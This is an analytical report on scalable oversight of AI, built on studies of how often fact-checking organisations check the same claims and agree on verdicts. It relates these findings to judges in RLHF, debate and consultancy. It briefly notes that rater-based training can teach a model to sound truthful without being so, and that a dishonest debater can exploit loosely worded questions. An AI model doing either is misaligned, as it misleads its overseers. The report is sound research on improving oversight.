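# Expert disagreement about facts and the oversight of AI systems

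## What do AI oversight methods need from a judge?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI whose work they could not check unaided. Most of its methods use a judge, the person, group or model whose decision the method treats as the standard. Training pushes the AI towards truth if the judge picks the true answer, but it is much less clear what training pushes towards if the judge cannot tell which answer is true, or if another equally competent judge would have picked differently.

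Researchers can study part of this problem without AI by comparing fact-checkers, organisations that select public claims, investigate them and publish a verdict on each. Independent fact-checkers sometimes rate the same claim. How often their verdicts match, and why they differ when they do, gives some idea of how much to expect of a judge.

### Why people may be unable to check an AI's answer

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions of scalable oversight now in use. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as making good use of limited human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, described it as supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Under the 2016 definition, people could check the work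 but lack the time, whereas under the 2022 definition they lack the knowledge or skill, and hiring more of them may not help.

Tasks differ in how far they exceed the supervisor's abilities. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as classifying an image. It then considers tasks that a person may be unable to do but can still judge, such as making a robot do a backflip. In harder tasks still, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to spot, so someone else has to point it out, and they may be wrong. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives an everyday example in which a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. AI agents have also increased the amount of work to be judged at once. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*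 (2026) describes an autonomous agent's full output as very difficult for even an expert to judge directly.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), worry most about "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on these tasks. A systematic error is one that judges share or repeat, so consulting more judges does not remove it.

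### Three methods, and where each one needs the truth

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. People score or rank the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. During further training, the reward model scores the first model's answers in place of a person. Truth matters at the rating step, because the data don't show whether a rater preferred an answer for being correct or for sounding correct. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the method trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. UK AISI explicitly assumes, in its work on rater error, that outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality" even when nobody can discern it straight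 away.

In debate, a method proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. The method relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge does not need to know the best destination in the world, but does need to be right about a small question at the end, such as how long a passport takes.

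Debate makes the judge's task smaller, but someone still has to do it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which calls debate the leading protocol, notes that in the standard version the debaters hold fixed, opposed positions and the judge must always settle their disagreement. Human judging time is also expensive, and Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the judge's decisions. That model would learn any oddities in the decisions. Formal work on debate treats the human's judgements as defining what is correct, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

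Consultancy is the comparison condition for debate. A single AI argues for an answer that the experimenters have assigned to it, which may be wrong, and the judge questions it and then decides. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, the assigned answer is right half the time. They meant it to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a non-expert must decide whether to believe an expert of unknown reliability, with no opponent to point out what the expert left out. As in debate, the judge must identify the true answer at the final decision, but with less help. Consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use, in which people typically review one model's answer, but it may be an unfairly weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that a consultant is handicapped if it must defend an answer it would not endorse, and prefers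 "open" consultancy, which drops that requirement.

Researchers can easily apply both protocols to public claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of the language model GPT-4o debate a claim over three rounds, one arguing that it is true and the other that it is false. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argues for whichever side it is assigned. These are still research set-ups, and in October 2026 *Comprehension Audits* reported no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production.

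### The answer key

Researchers also need ground truth to test whether a method works. Ground truth is the answer they treat as correct when they score a judge, a label or a model. Bowman and colleagues describe a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In this design, the model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. For instance, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician. The experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result. A simpler variant replaces the experts with an existing test that has an answer key.

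Debate experiments and sandwiching both require someone to supply an answer key, and the choice of questions can make that key look more reliable than it would be for other questions. Michael and colleagues took their reading questions from a set in which every annotator with unlimited time had found the correct answer. This is a sensible way to test whether debate moves a judge towards a known answer, but it excludes any question on which careful readers had disagreed. Sandwiching has no obvious procedure for cases where two clinicians grade the same advice differently.

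Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that alignment research has examined human judgement remarkably little, given that it enters at every stage, from curating training data to overseeing finished systems at work. They name five bottlenecks that hold human supervision back:

- judgement that is biased and shifts with the context
- values that differ from person to person and remain in dispute
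- too little attention, and too slow a pace, for the amount of work to be checked
- difficulty with counterfactuals, that is, with working out what would have happened otherwise
- checking that stops where the judge's own expertise does

The list includes contested values but has no separate item for contested facts. Disputes between experts about facts involve at least two of the five items, biased judgement and limited expertise, and it is not obvious that more expertise would settle them. In a related workshop paper, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues raise the underlying question of what human feedback signals measure.

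### How a fact-checker reaches a verdict

Fact-checking is a small profession with written rules. Ryan (2026) counted 437 active projects worldwide in *2026 census* for the Duke Reporters' Lab, down from a high of 464 in 2024. Many belong to the International Fact-Checking Network, whose independent assessors test applicants against 31 criteria. The network's code (*The commitments of the Code of Principles*) requires members to present the evidence for and against a claim, check its key elements against more than one source where more than one exists, and identify their sources well enough for readers to replicate the work.

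According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), staff at the American fact-checking site search speeches, advertisements and posts for statements that rest on a verifiable fact, matter, are likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder whether they are true. A writer then gathers evidence, usually starting by asking the speaker for support (Ballotpedia, *The methodologies of fact-checking*), and goes on to official data, news reports and on-the-record interviews. The writer drafts an article and recommends one of six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False, or Pants on Fire for a ridiculous falsehood. A panel of at least three editors makes the final decision.

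Lucas Graves, a researcher who sat in on 25 of these panels, reported that two of the three editors must agree and that usually all three do. Many meetings took ten or fifteen minutes, but a few took hours, and once an indecisive editor had to be replaced before the panel could rule. The editors may therefore have disagreed before settling on the single rating that readers see.

Other organisations end the process differently. The *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column gave false or misleading claims one to four Pinocchios. FactCheck.org, a project of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives no rating. Brooks Jackson, its former director, thought ratings were inherently subjective. Some statements are clearly true and some provably false, but he saw no agreed way to measure the degree of falsehood in between.

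### Error, disagreement and loose questions

Jackson's example, which Ballotpedia reproduces, was a senator's statement that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the poll that PolitiFact cited, 40 percent called themselves conservative, 35 percent moderate and 21 percent liberal. PolitiFact rated the statement Mostly True and later Half True. Jackson said FactCheck.org would have called it false, but added that conservatives were the largest of the three groups.

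PolitiFact and Jackson had the same poll figures but reached different verdicts, probably because the question "how accurate was the senator?" has no single answer as worded. The answer depends on whether the fact-checker judges the senator's literal words or the point behind them. By contrast, a fact-checker who misread the poll and reported 60 percent would be making an error, because the question of what the poll found has only one answer.

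Judges can disagree because at least one of them has made an error or because the question is underspecified, meaning that it has no single answer as worded. If a question has a single answer, two judges who disagree can't both be right, though two who agree may both be wrong. If the question is underspecified, they can disagree without either being mistaken. Anyone can detect disagreement by comparing verdicts, but detecting an error requires an answer key.

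A contested claim is a factual claim on which informed people who have looked at the evidence give different verdicts, whatever the reason. Sometimes they disagree because the claim's exact wording isn't settled yet. Before a State of the Union address, PolitiFact checked White House job figures and found them correct, but its staff could not choose between Half True and Mostly True. They decided the rating would depend on how directly President Obama linked the figures to his own policies.

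Different causes of disagreement can look the same in training data, where they all appear as mismatched ratings, but they need very different remedies. A judge who misread the evidence needs better evidence or more time. Neither helps if the question lacks a single answer, in which case someone has to rewrite it. Loose wording also gives a dishonest debater something to exploit, and UK AISI lists this weakness among the known flaws of early debate protocols.

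### What fact-checkers can stand in for

Fact-checkers are useful substitutes for the judge in an oversight method. They are trained, work to published standards, and have far more time per claim than a rater comparing two chatbot answers is likely to get. Separate organisations reach their verdicts without a common panel and publish them with the evidence, so an outsider can compare them. If they disagree, haste and ignorance are unlikely explanations. PolitiFact's Adair writes that "reasonable people can reach different conclusions about a claim". However, the organisations are not fully independent, because PolitiFact and FactCheck.org both rely on government statistics, and a flaw in a shared source would mislead both.

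The comparison is weaker in other respects. Fact-checkers' verdicts can reflect more than an estimate of truth. PolitiFact places the burden of proof on the speaker, and the *Post* could give more Pinocchios to a politician who kept repeating a debunked figure, even though repeating a figure doesn't make it more false. A rater who is asked only which of two answers is correct has a narrower job. Fact-checkers also don't normally face an advocate who knows far more than they do and can tailor every argument to them, which is the main concern in scalable oversight.

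Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check. *Process*, from the Northern Irish organisation FactCheckNI, states a preference for "well-defined claims" and publicly available data, which should remove many of the vaguest cases before anyone rates them. An AI system's answers are not filtered this way. Other selection rules favour doubtful claims. PolitiFact's staff, according to *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, ask whether a statement seems misleading or sounds wrong, and FactCheck.org's writers, by Graves's account, often drop a claim once it proves true. It is hard to say whether the remaining claims are easier or harder to agree on than the questions an AI's overseer would face. Because each organisation makes its own selection, researchers can compare two fact-checkers' verdicts only on claims that both chose to check.

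## How often do fact-checkers examine the same claims?

Fact-checkers rarely examine the same claims. In large collections of fact-checks, researchers have found more than one check for 3 to 12 percent of claims, though one study of Donald Trump's statements found an overlap of 77 percent. The figures differ partly because the researchers started from different pools of claims, used different rules for deciding when two claims were the same, and divided by different totals.

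### One overlap, several percentages

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and reported that only one in 10 statements was checked by both. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) describe Lim's data in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. Lim collected 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 *Post* articles on statements by the 2016 presidential candidates, covering September 2013 to November 2016. Two raters compared the titles, labelled statements as overlapping, "murky" (similar but not the same) or neither, and found 77 overlapping claims.

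Dividing 77 by all 1,503 articles gives about 5 percent, half of what Lim reported. Lim probably counted two articles for each overlapping claim, one from each organisation, which gives 154 of the 1,503 articles, or 10.2 percent. Lim's preliminary version also fits this explanation. According to the journalism institute Poynter (2017), that version had 71 overlapping claims among 1,135 PolitiFact and 240 *Post* checks, or 10.3 percent when counted the same way.

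The same 77 claims make up 6.5 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 24 percent of the *Post*'s. The 24 percent is the share of the *Post*'s verdicts that have a PolitiFact counterpart.

### Matching claims by machine

Comparing claims by hand is impractical for larger archives. Lee and colleagues had 11,639 articles from Snopes, an American site that investigates rumours and online misinformation, and 10,710 from PolitiFact, or almost 125 million possible pairs. They used software that scores two claims by the words they share, giving rare words more weight than common ones. They counted a pair as matching if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1. They found that 749 Snopes claims (6.4 percent) had a match at PolitiFact, and 722 PolitiFact claims (6.7 percent) had one at Snopes. The two counts differ because a single claim can be the closest match for several claims from the other site.

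Lee and colleagues picked the 0.5 threshold by testing the software on Lim's hand-labelled claims. In that test, 75 percent of the matches it proposed were real, and it found 69 percent of the real ones. If those rates held in the larger archive, the false matches and the missed ones would nearly cancel out, and the true overlap would be about 7 percent. They may not hold, because the researchers tuned and scored the method on the same data. Individual matches are also less reliable than the total. Of the 228 pairs with differing ratings, which the team later read by hand, 57 concerned different key facts. For example, the software had matched a claim that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 2021 with a claim that only one did.

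Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, aimed to cover nearly all fact-checking in English. They began with 42 organisations that listed English as a main language and had signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code or its European equivalent. Early in 2025 they copied the fact-checks from 39 of these organisations' websites, but paywalls and technical barriers kept them out of the other three, including the *Post*'s. The dataset contains 118,112 fact-checks dating from 1995 to 2025.

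These organisations word their verdicts differently, so Altuncu and colleagues reduced them to six labels: true, partially true, false, misleading, unverifiable and other. They labelled by hand 68 short verdicts that were easy to classify, which covered 72,309 fact-checks. They trained a language model on those examples to label the rest, and reviewed the 1,564 lowest-confidence labels. The model correctly labelled about 85 percent of the examples held back from training. But those examples came from the easy group, so the model may have been less accurate on the roughly 45,000 fact-checks it was used to label.

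The researchers identified overlapping claims using sentence embeddings, in which a language model turns each claim into a list of numbers so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists. They labelled 1,000 pairs by hand and chose a similarity threshold of 0.88, above which 95 percent of the sampled pairs were real matches. By this measure, more than one organisation had checked 2,977 of the 113,762 unique claims, or 2.6 percent. Those claims account for 7,327 fact-checks, 6.2 percent of the total. The real overlap is probably higher, because a strict threshold misses shared claims that organisations phrased differently.

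Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, applied a similar technique to 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages and found that 11.7 percent of claims had more than one check. A third of these repeated claims crossed from one language to another. Altuncu and colleagues report that a later version of the study, with 264,487 fact-checks and a threshold of 0.875, found a share of 10.26 percent. That threshold looks almost identical to the one in FACTors, but the two teams used different embedding models, so their scores may not be comparable.

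Quelle and colleagues also grouped claims more loosely. They linked any two claims whose similarity was above the threshold and treated every connected chain as one claim, so claims at opposite ends of a chain might not resemble each other much. They removed repeats by the same publisher only when the wording was nearly identical, so "more than once" may include some cases of an organisation returning to a subject it had already covered.

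### When everyone is watching the same speaker

Fact-checkers examine more of the same claims when they all cover one event. *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions*, by Tucker (2016), looked at seven American news organisations during the second presidential debate of 2016. Together they checked 81 claims, and more than one outlet checked 24 of them (30 percent).

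*Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates* (Lelo, 2023) studied five Brazilian organisations during the presidential debates of 2022. Altuncu and colleagues report that 142 of 600 fact-checks overlapped, or 24 percent. But they use the same wording for Lim's 77, which were claims with two checks each. If Lelo's 142 are also claims, at least 284 of the 600 fact-checks overlapped, or 47 percent.

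The 77 percent comes from Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*. They searched a *Post* database for 513 statements that Trump made as president and that PolitiFact rated Half True or lower. Two coders looked for a shared phrase, a date within three days and the same topic, and found 397 of the 513. The *Post* had tried to record every false or misleading statement Trump made in office, so its database of 30,573 statements was bound to contain most of those PolitiFact had picked out. The 397 matches are only about 1.3 percent of the *Post*'s entries.

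Overlap with other organisations was much lower. Of 100 randomly sampled Trump statements that PolitiFact had checked, Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org 21. Markowitz and colleagues also looked at President Biden's first 100 days. The *Post*'s 78 entries for that period included 6 of the 11 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or lower, but this is too small a sample to support much of a conclusion.

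| Study | Organisations and period | Rule for matching claims | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact and the *Post* on 2016 candidates, 2013–2016 | Two raters compared article titles | 77 claims; their 154 checks are 10.2% of 1,503 |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact, 2016–2022 | Shared words, score of 0.5 or more | 749 of 11,639 Snopes claims (6.4%) |
| Markowitz and colleagues | PolitiFact and the *Post* on Trump as president | Two coders compared phrase, date and topic | 397 of 513 PolitiFact checks (77.4%) |
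| Tucker | Seven US outlets, one debate in 2016 | Same claim within the debate | 24 of 81 claims (30%) |
| Lelo | Five Brazilian organisations, 2022 debates | Same claim within the debates | 142 of 600 checks (24%) |
| Quelle and colleagues, later version | Over 100 organisations in 95 languages, 2018–2024 | Embedding similarity above 0.875 | 10.26% of claims |
| Altuncu and colleagues | 39 organisations in English, 1995–2025 | Embedding similarity of 0.88 or more | 2,977 of 113,762 unique claims (2.6%) |

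Part of the spread in the table comes from different ways of counting. Counting fact-checks rather than unique claims raises the FACTors figure from 2.6 to 6.2 percent, much closer to Lim's 10.2 percent. Archive size also matters, because a small organisation's claims are more likely to appear in a large organisation's archive than the reverse.

How often fact-checkers examine the same claims probably depends most on the pool of claims they draw from. Lee and colleagues also compared Snopes and PolitiFact with two smaller organisations of similar size. Of the US-related claims checked by Logically, a company that combines human staff with AI, 9.6 percent had a match at PolitiFact. For the Australian Associated Press, which mostly checks Australian claims, the figure was under 1 percent. FACTors combines fact-checks from 39 organisations in different countries over 30 years, and most of these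 organisations had little occasion to check the same claims.

### What makes a claim worth checking

Fact-checkers cannot check most claims. According to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, state and local outlets in the United States published 976 fact-checks of more than 1,300 claims between January 2022 and that year's election, but thousands more claims went unchecked.

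Cazzamatta (2025), in *The truth game*, interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analysed 3,154 debunking articles from eight countries to find out how fact-checkers choose which claims to check. Fact-checkers first required that evidence could settle the claim, that this evidence was available, and that the claim was already widespread, so that a fact-check would not give a falsehood a larger audience. Among claims that met these conditions, they considered reach, the prominence of the speaker or target, timeliness and relevance.

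Organisations weigh these factors differently. Cazzamatta found that independent fact-checkers particularly value requests from users, while news agencies and established media care more about timeliness. *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators* (Cazzamatta, 2025), a study of European news agencies, found that online rumours made up 90 to 100 percent of the articles from every agency except the German dpa. A team looking for viral posts and a team listening to parliamentary speeches could therefore apply the same criteria and almost never check the same claim. Prominence and timeliness also help explain why overlap is higher for presidential debates, when many organisations are listening to the same few people on the same evening.

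### Few of the chosen claims are true

Fact-checkers mostly publish verdicts on claims that turn out to be wrong. Lee and colleagues found that 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of Snopes's ended in True or Mostly True. Wack and Warren calculated the share for all of FACTors in *Fact-check? True!* (October 2026). Of the claims rated true, partially true, false or misleading, 8 percent were rated true, or 11 percent with Mostly True included. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median was 1.1 percent. The share of true verdicts fell from 13 percent in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024, partly because newer organisations joined the pool.

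Wack and Warren compared this record with the answers of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. Users can reply to a post by asking Grok whether it is true. Grok answers most of these requests, so it does not select claims the way fact-checkers do. They sampled 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and used another AI model to classify Grok's replies. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called true or false, it called 51.4 percent true.

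The gap between 51.4 and 8 percent is somewhat exaggerated, because the fact-checkers' total includes partly true and misleading claims while Grok's leaves out mixed verdicts. Across all posts with an answer, Grok rated 40 percent true, still five times the fact-checkers' share. Grok can also be wrong. In a sample of its verdicts, the AI search service Perplexity agreed with 84 percent of the "true" ones and 80 percent of the "false" ones. Errors in the two directions largely offset each other, and the true share was 50.2 percent with Perplexity's judgements as the reference.

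Neither set of claims is a random sample of what people say. Users ask Grok about posts they doubt, or sometimes want to mock, and the study covers one platform for two months. But the comparison suggests that fact-checkers' low share of true verdicts owes much to how they choose claims. Wisconsin Watch, a local news organisation, is an exception among the professionals. It answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and 74 percent of its checks in FACTors found the claim true.

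Volunteers also chose differently from the people asking questions, even though both groups were using X, often within hours of each other. Only 15.6 percent of the posts in Wack and Warren's final sample had a note, displayed or not, from Community Notes, X's system for letting users attach corrections to posts.

### What the overlap leaves out

Even strong agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact on the 749 matching claims is not direct evidence about the other 10,890 claims that Snopes checked. The matching claims are also not a representative sample, because both organisations had to find each one important and checkable enough to spend time on.

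The direction of this bias is unclear. Fact-checkers drop claims for which the evidence is missing, and competent people would probably disagree about those more often than usual, so agreement on the overlap may overstate agreement in general. But the overlap also favours prominent politicians, and Lim suspected that politicians sometimes make their language ambiguous on purpose, which could lower agreement. I expect the first effect to be larger for claims in general, but no overlap study can test this.

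Fact-checkers can disagree about a claim even when only one of them publishes a verdict. In Markowitz and colleagues' data, the *Post*'s database contained about 80 percent of the statements that PolitiFact rated Mostly False or worse, but only 65 percent of those it rated Half True. The *Post* may never have checked the missing statements, or it may have checked them and found them acceptable, since its database held only statements that earned at least two Pinocchios. In the second case, the two organisations disagreed about the verdict, but the study recorded a difference in selection. The same can happen when FactCheck.org drops a claim that proves true, because it then publishes no verdict to compare.

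People who oversee AI systems also have to choose which parts to inspect when an agent's output is too long to read in full. Two careful reviewers with the same standards could inspect mostly different parts, and comparing their verdicts on the few parts they both inspected would not show what either had missed. In debate, the debaters make some of these choices by deciding which points to present to the judge, but someone still has to decide which questions are worth debating.

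Selection also affects what a model learns from the verdicts. If a developer trained an automated judge on the FACTors claims that Wack and Warren counted, it could match the fact-checkers' labels on 92 percent of them by always answering "not true", without learning anything about evidence. On the posts that X users asked about, the same judge would match Grok's true-or-false verdicts slightly less than half the time.

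## How often do fact-checkers agree on a verdict?

When two fact-checking organisations rate the same claim, they give it the same rating roughly two-thirds of the time. When researchers reduce the ratings to basically true or basically false, agreement rises, in some comparisons to 95 percent or more. Researchers' results differ much less than their descriptions of them, which range from a "widespread lack of consistency" to a high level of agreement.

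### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict, can be misleadingly high when both raters use one verdict most of the time. Suppose two organisations each rate 90 percent of claims false and the rest true. If they assigned these verdicts at random, both would say "false" on 81 percent of claims (0.9 × 0.9) and "true" on 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82 percent of the time.

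Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and rescales the rest:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is raw agreement and p_e is chance agreement. If the two organisations agree on 95 percent of claims, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. This means their agreement is about 72 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Of 200 claims, both organisations call 175 false and 15 true, and they split on the other 10. They agree on 95% of all the claims, but on only 15 of the 25 that at least one of them calls true. Raw agreement mostly reflects the easy majority of false claims, while kappa gives much more weight to the rare verdict.

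Kappa therefore depends on the mix of claims as well as on the raters. With the same 95 percent raw agreement, it would be 0.90 if half the verdicts were "true". Wack and Warren found that only 8 percent of fact-checkers' verdicts were "true", a slightly more lopsided mix than in the worked example. Two organisations with that mix would agree on "true or not" 85 percent of the time by chance, so raw agreement of 95 percent would give a kappa of 0.66.

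Kappa can become almost meaningless when the data are very lopsided. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored the form of legal summaries. They gave identical scores 79 percent of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11, which is worse than chance. Nearly all their scores were 4 or 5, so they would have agreed about as often by chance. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) describes a milder case, with 95 percent raw agreement but only moderate kappa, and recommends always reporting the two figures together.

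"Moderate" comes from a widely used set of labels that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed. On their scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. These cutoffs are conventions, and they don't account for how unevenly the verdicts are spread across categories. Ordinary kappa also treats all disagreements the same, so a split between False and Mostly False counts as much as one between False and True. Weighted versions count smaller disagreements less.

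### True or false

Agreement is highest in studies that divide verdicts into only two groups. Michelle Amazeen, a mass communications scholar, compared fact-checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US presidential campaigns. A table in the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims from these advertisements, each checked by at least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Agreement ranged from 95 to 100 percent, depending on which organisations had checked the claim. That works out at about three disagreements in total.

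According to Poynter, Amazeen counted all grades of inaccuracy as the same verdict, so ratings of one Pinocchio and Pants on Fire would count as agreement. She told Poynter that she did this because her earlier work had found little correspondence between the two organisations' scales. One Pinocchio, for example, did not consistently match Mostly True. Despite her high figure, the organisations could therefore have disagreed a good deal about how inaccurate an advertisement was. Chance agreement was probably also high. If each organisation found 95 percent of the claims inaccurate, for instance, they would agree about 90 percent of the time by chance.

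Markowitz and colleagues also reported nearly complete agreement on what they call bottom-line veracity. Their largest comparison, between PolitiFact and the *Post* on Donald Trump's statements as president, can't establish this by itself because both sets excluded statements rated true. Any statement that appeared in both sets had therefore received a negative rating from both fact-checkers.

To look for disagreement in the other direction, they searched the *Post*'s database for the 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and found only one of them there. The database contained about four-fifths of the statements that PolitiFact considered Mostly False or worse, so if the *Post* had thought many of the 64 misleading, more should have turned up. But the search relied on exact wording, so it could have missed some.

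Snopes and FactCheck.org provide a more direct test, because both can publish a favourable verdict. In the random sample of PolitiFact's Trump checks, Snopes had also covered 8 of the statements and FactCheck.org had covered 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about the truth of any of them. But PolitiFact had rated only 3 of the 21 True or Mostly True. Finding no disagreements in 21 statements is also statistically consistent with a real disagreement rate as high as 13 percent.

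Markowitz and colleagues then fact-checked 10 statements without consulting any published fact-checks. All four researchers agreed on 8. On each of the other two, three agreed and the fourth leaned towards "false" but thought the evidence too ambiguous to say so. If the only options had been "true" and "false", the fourth would probably have agreed with the rest.

### How false is it?

Agreement falls when the scale has more steps. Lim found 77 claims that both PolitiFact and the *Post* had checked, and Altuncu and colleagues report that the verdicts matched on 49 of them, or 64 percent. Lim's kappa was 0.47 on a five-point scale, according to The Washington Stand's *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (2024). The Washington Stand is an outlet of the Family Research Council, an advocacy group that has disputed fact-checkers' ratings of its own posts, but the number appears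 sound. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) also cites agreement of 0.47 from a comparison of well-known organisations.

Raw agreement of 64 percent and a kappa of 0.47 imply chance agreement of about 31 percent. This is much lower than in the two-verdict example because the ratings were spread over five categories. Lim's raw agreement is far below Amazeen's, but the gap between their kappas would therefore probably be smaller.

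Lim's conclusions became milder between the 2017 draft and the 2018 article, although kappa had, if anything, gone down slightly. The draft's abstract reported a kappa of 0.52, and Lim wrote that there was "little agreement" in the ratings and that the figure was much lower than social scientists would accept in their own coding. In the 2018 abstract, Lim wrote that the two organisations "performed fairly well on outright falsehoods or obvious truths" but agreed much less often on statements in the range of Half True or Mostly False. Both kappa values are "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, and the 2018 wording is more useful because it shows where the organisations disagreed.

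The draft also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", which led to headlines saying fact-checkers could not agree on what is true. Poynter checked the draft's tables and found no completely opposite ratings, and no claim that got the best rating from one organisation and the second-worst from the other. Lim had split each scale into a favourable and an unfavourable side, with PolitiFact's Half True and the *Post*'s Two Pinocchios on the favourable side. Half True and Three Pinocchios therefore counted as opposites, though they are adjacent on the five-point scale. Poynter counted 15 split pairs rather than 14, so both ratings fell on the same side for about 79 percent of claims.

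Reducing a scale to two categories doesn't always produce near-perfect agreement. Amazeen separated accurate claims from those with any inaccuracy, and few claims in campaign advertisements are likely to fall close to that boundary. Lim split the scale in the middle, where ratings vary most.

Markowitz and colleagues also found weak agreement in the middle of the scale when they compared 109 of Trump's statements that both the *Post* and PolitiFact had rated. Among statements PolitiFact rated Half True, the *Post*'s Pinocchio ratings were almost random, but the two organisations nearly always agreed about statements rated Pants on Fire. For example, the *Post* gave four Pinocchios, its harshest ordinary rating, to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection. PolitiFact rated the claim Half True because he had once received a personal award for donating land in New York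 State.

The scale itself produces some of this pattern. True has only one neighbouring rating, while Half True has one on each side, so even fact-checkers who were equally unsure about every claim would give the same exact rating less often in the middle of the scale. But this is unlikely to explain a nearly random scatter of ratings.

Across the 109 statements, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.45, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Markowitz and colleagues call this moderate. Unlike kappa, a correlation does not fall when one organisation is consistently harsher than the other. The researchers had to leave out statements at the true end of the scale, which probably lowered the correlation. Allen and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.66 from another study, which compared PolitiFact with FactCheck.org.

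Only 6 of the 109 pairs were two categories apart. The other 94 percent were identical or adjacent, but this standard is easy to meet on a short scale. If both organisations use three categories, only two of the nine possible combinations are two categories apart.

### From 228 disagreements to one

Two studies from 2023 found nearly the same rate of raw agreement but drew opposite conclusions. According to Altuncu and colleagues, Lelo found that fact-checkers agreed on the verdict in 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks of Brazil's 2022 presidential debates, or 68 percent, and described this as a widespread lack of consistency. Lee and colleagues found that Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to 521 of 749 matching claims, or 69.6 percent, and concluded that agreement was high.

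Lee and colleagues reached that conclusion by reducing the disagreements in stages. They first combined True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False. This added only 35 matching verdicts, for a total of 556, or 74.2 percent. The gain was probably small because Snopes also has ratings such as Mixture, Unproven and Miscaptioned, which belong to neither side. Starting from PolitiFact's claims instead of Snopes's made almost no difference. The ratings were identical for 69.5 percent of claims and on the same side for 74.5 percent.

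They then read all 228 pairs with differing ratings and attributed 227 to differences in the rating scales, the focus of the check, its timing or the claim itself. The remaining pair was a contradiction about a remark by the politician Ben Carson. People most readily quote the figure of one contradiction in 749 claims, but it is a narrower measure than the 69.6 percent because it counts only incompatible conclusions about the same facts. A reader or a computer program that saw only the published ratings would find 228 mismatches.

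The review was also one-sided, because the team did not read the 521 pairs with identical ratings. Removing only the 57 false matches found among the 228 pairs with different ratings raises agreement to 75 percent (521 of 692). But the identically rated pairs must contain false matches too, since two unrelated rumours can both be rated False. In the team's own test of the matching software, a quarter of the proposed matches were wrong, the same share as among the 228. If a quarter of the identically rated pairs are also false matches, agreement on correctly matched claims falls back to about 70 percent.

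An error in one summary of this research makes agreement look even higher. Altuncu and colleagues write that Lee and colleagues found 228 diverging cases "(6.5%)" among 749 matching claims. The correct share is 30.4 percent, while 6.5 percent is the proportion of claims that had a match at the other organisation. Anyone relying on the summary would conclude that the two organisations gave the same rating more than 93 percent of the time.

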